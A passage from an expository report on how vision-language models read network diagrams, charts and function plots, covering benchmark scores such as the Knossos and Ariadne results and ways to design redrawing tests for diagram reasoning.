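In another test, models had to list every arrow in a drawing. The *F1 score* for this task combines the share of listed arrows that are correct with the share of true arrows that the model lists. GPT-4o scored 0.50. A model that found every connection but guessed each direction would score about the same, though other combinations of errors could too. The original CLIP component scored 0.668 when Terashita and colleagues attached a small language model and trained it for the task. The CLIP component's output therefore probably contained some information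 about direction that the simple classifier had missed.

Models make similar mistakes on other kinds of diagrams. *ERUnderstand* (2026) tested ten models on diagrams that describe how databases are organised. The models recovered basic elements well, with F1 scores from 0.89 to 1.00, but did much worse on complex relationships. Recurring causes of error included favouring items drawn close together and relying on what the words suggested.

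### Complete networks

The newest results are more encouraging. *Knossos and Ariadne* (Guo, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) tested models on extracting every node and connection from 1,200 computer-generated diagrams. GPT-5.6 and Claude Opus 5 (both 2026) found the nodes almost perfectly, with F1 scores of 96.8% and 97.4%. The table shows their F1 scores for connections, with GPT-4o (2024) for comparison.

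| Diagram | GPT-4o | Claude Opus 5 | GPT-5.6 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Food web | 16.8% | 54.7% | 61.9% |
| Network | 43.3% | 51.1% | 91.0% |
| Workflow | 46.8% | 85.6% | 80.5% |
| Natural process | 43.1% | 96.5% | 89.6% |
| Circuit | 30.5% | 56.9% | 77.0% |
| Map route | 67.0% | 77.5% | 86.6% |
| Average | 41.2% | 70.4% | 81.1% |

GPT-5.6 did worst on food webs, where one might expect knowledge of animals to help most. Arrow direction no longer seems to be its main difficulty, since it scored 86.7% on map routes whether the connections ran one way or both ways. Across all six kinds of diagram, its score fell from 94.4% on simple examples to 76.8% on difficult ones, which generally have more connections and crossing lines. These errors are mostly in perception. The crossings carry no meaning, but they make the lines harder to follow, much as extra lines did in the geometry figures of MathLens.

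Guo and colleagues also trained a small open model, Qwen3-VL-8B (2025), to list the nodes first and then find the connections from a few nodes at a time. Its score for connections rose from 46.1% to 91.6%, above GPT-5.6's. But on two sets of real diagrams it scored 68.6% and 53.2%, while GPT-5.6 scored 80.3% and 68.7%. The training evidently taught it some methods that work better on the generated drawings than on real ones.

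These scores don't show whether a model would give the same answer if the same network were laid out differently, because Guo and colleagues don't report results for pairs of drawings of one network. Their generator would make this easy to test, since it sets the connections before it places the nodes.

### Charts and function plots

A reader may draw conclusions from measurements of a chart. As an example of a diagram with meaningful lengths, De Toffoli gives a line on which city names are spaced by their distance from Indianapolis. Louisville is much farther along the line than Bloomington, so the reader may conclude that it is farther away. De Toffoli also points out that a small change to the graph of a function makes it the graph of a different function, but that software can still draw such graphs reliably.

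A reader can take values from a chart by eye, but only approximately. If a bar chart has gridlines every 10 units, a reader may be able to put a bar at about 38, but not to tell 38.0 from 38.2. Two bars that look equal show that the values are about equal, not that they are identical. Bar lengths are proportional to the values only if the axis starts at zero. If it starts at 50, a bar for 52 is twice as long as a bar for 51, although the values differ by only about 2%.

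The distinction also applies to plotted functions. The curves y = x and y = x + 0.001 sin(50x) would look identical on an ordinary plot. A solver can use either plot to estimate that y is about 0.5 when x is 0.5, but not to prove that the function is linear. Neither plot shows what the function does outside the plotted range.

Even within that range, philosophers disagree about what a plot can prove. James Robert Brown thinks that the picture alone makes it certain that a continuous curve running from below the horizontal axis to above it meets the axis. Marcus Giaquinto disagrees, because the crossing point could be missing if only rational numbers existed, as could the point where the circles meet in Euclid's first proposition. Jody Azzouni replies that a convention can settle which curves the picture represents, such as smooth curves over the real numbers. What the solver may infer then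 depends on the convention, as it does with exam figures.

The DynaMath question about the graph of |x − a| shows how errors are classified differently for graphs. A model is allowed to use the position of the corner, so when GPT-4o placed it at x = 0 in a shifted graph, the error was a misreading. GPT-5.5's ability to estimate lengths could provide a shortcut in geometry, but it is part of what a chart question should test.

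### Adapting the geometry tests

Removing the figure works as a test for any kind of diagram, as does planting a misleading cue and checking whether the model mentions it. For networks, it also helps to remove only the arrows, as Hou and colleagues did, because a model may be able to guess the answer from the labels alone.

The redrawing test uses the same procedure and formulas for every notation, but each notation needs its own list of permitted features. The table gives examples of changes a tester could make.

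| Problem | Change that should not affect the answer | Change that should |
|---|---|---|
| Network drawing | Move the nodes and keep the connections | Reverse an arrow that the answer depends on |
| Syllogism with its premises in words | Move circle C to another position that the premises allow | Change a premise in the text and redraw the circles to match |
| Question about an Euler diagram alone | Resize the circles and keep their overlaps | Move circle C from outside A to inside it |
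| Bar chart | Rescale the axis and the bars together | Lengthen one bar and keep the axis |

*Prior Bias in Vision Language Models on UML Diagram Interpretation* (2026) uses pairs of this kind for software diagrams. The two drawings in a pair have the same names, layout and questions, but arrows that point in opposite directions. For example, a model that ignores the arrow and relies on the names will answer that "Dog" is a kind of "Animal" for both drawings.

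Drawing a figure off scale doesn't work as a test for most network drawings, because their line lengths have no meaning. In a bar chart with printed values, a bar of the wrong length contradicts its label. The tester should score that as a conflict between two sources rather than assume the label takes precedence.

Checking a solution step by step requires rules for the notation. For a network, a program can check each claimed connection against the list of connections used to draw the network. For syllogisms, Sun-Joo Shin's extended version of Venn diagrams has sound and complete rules, so a checker could use them to decide whether a conclusion follows without choosing where C goes.
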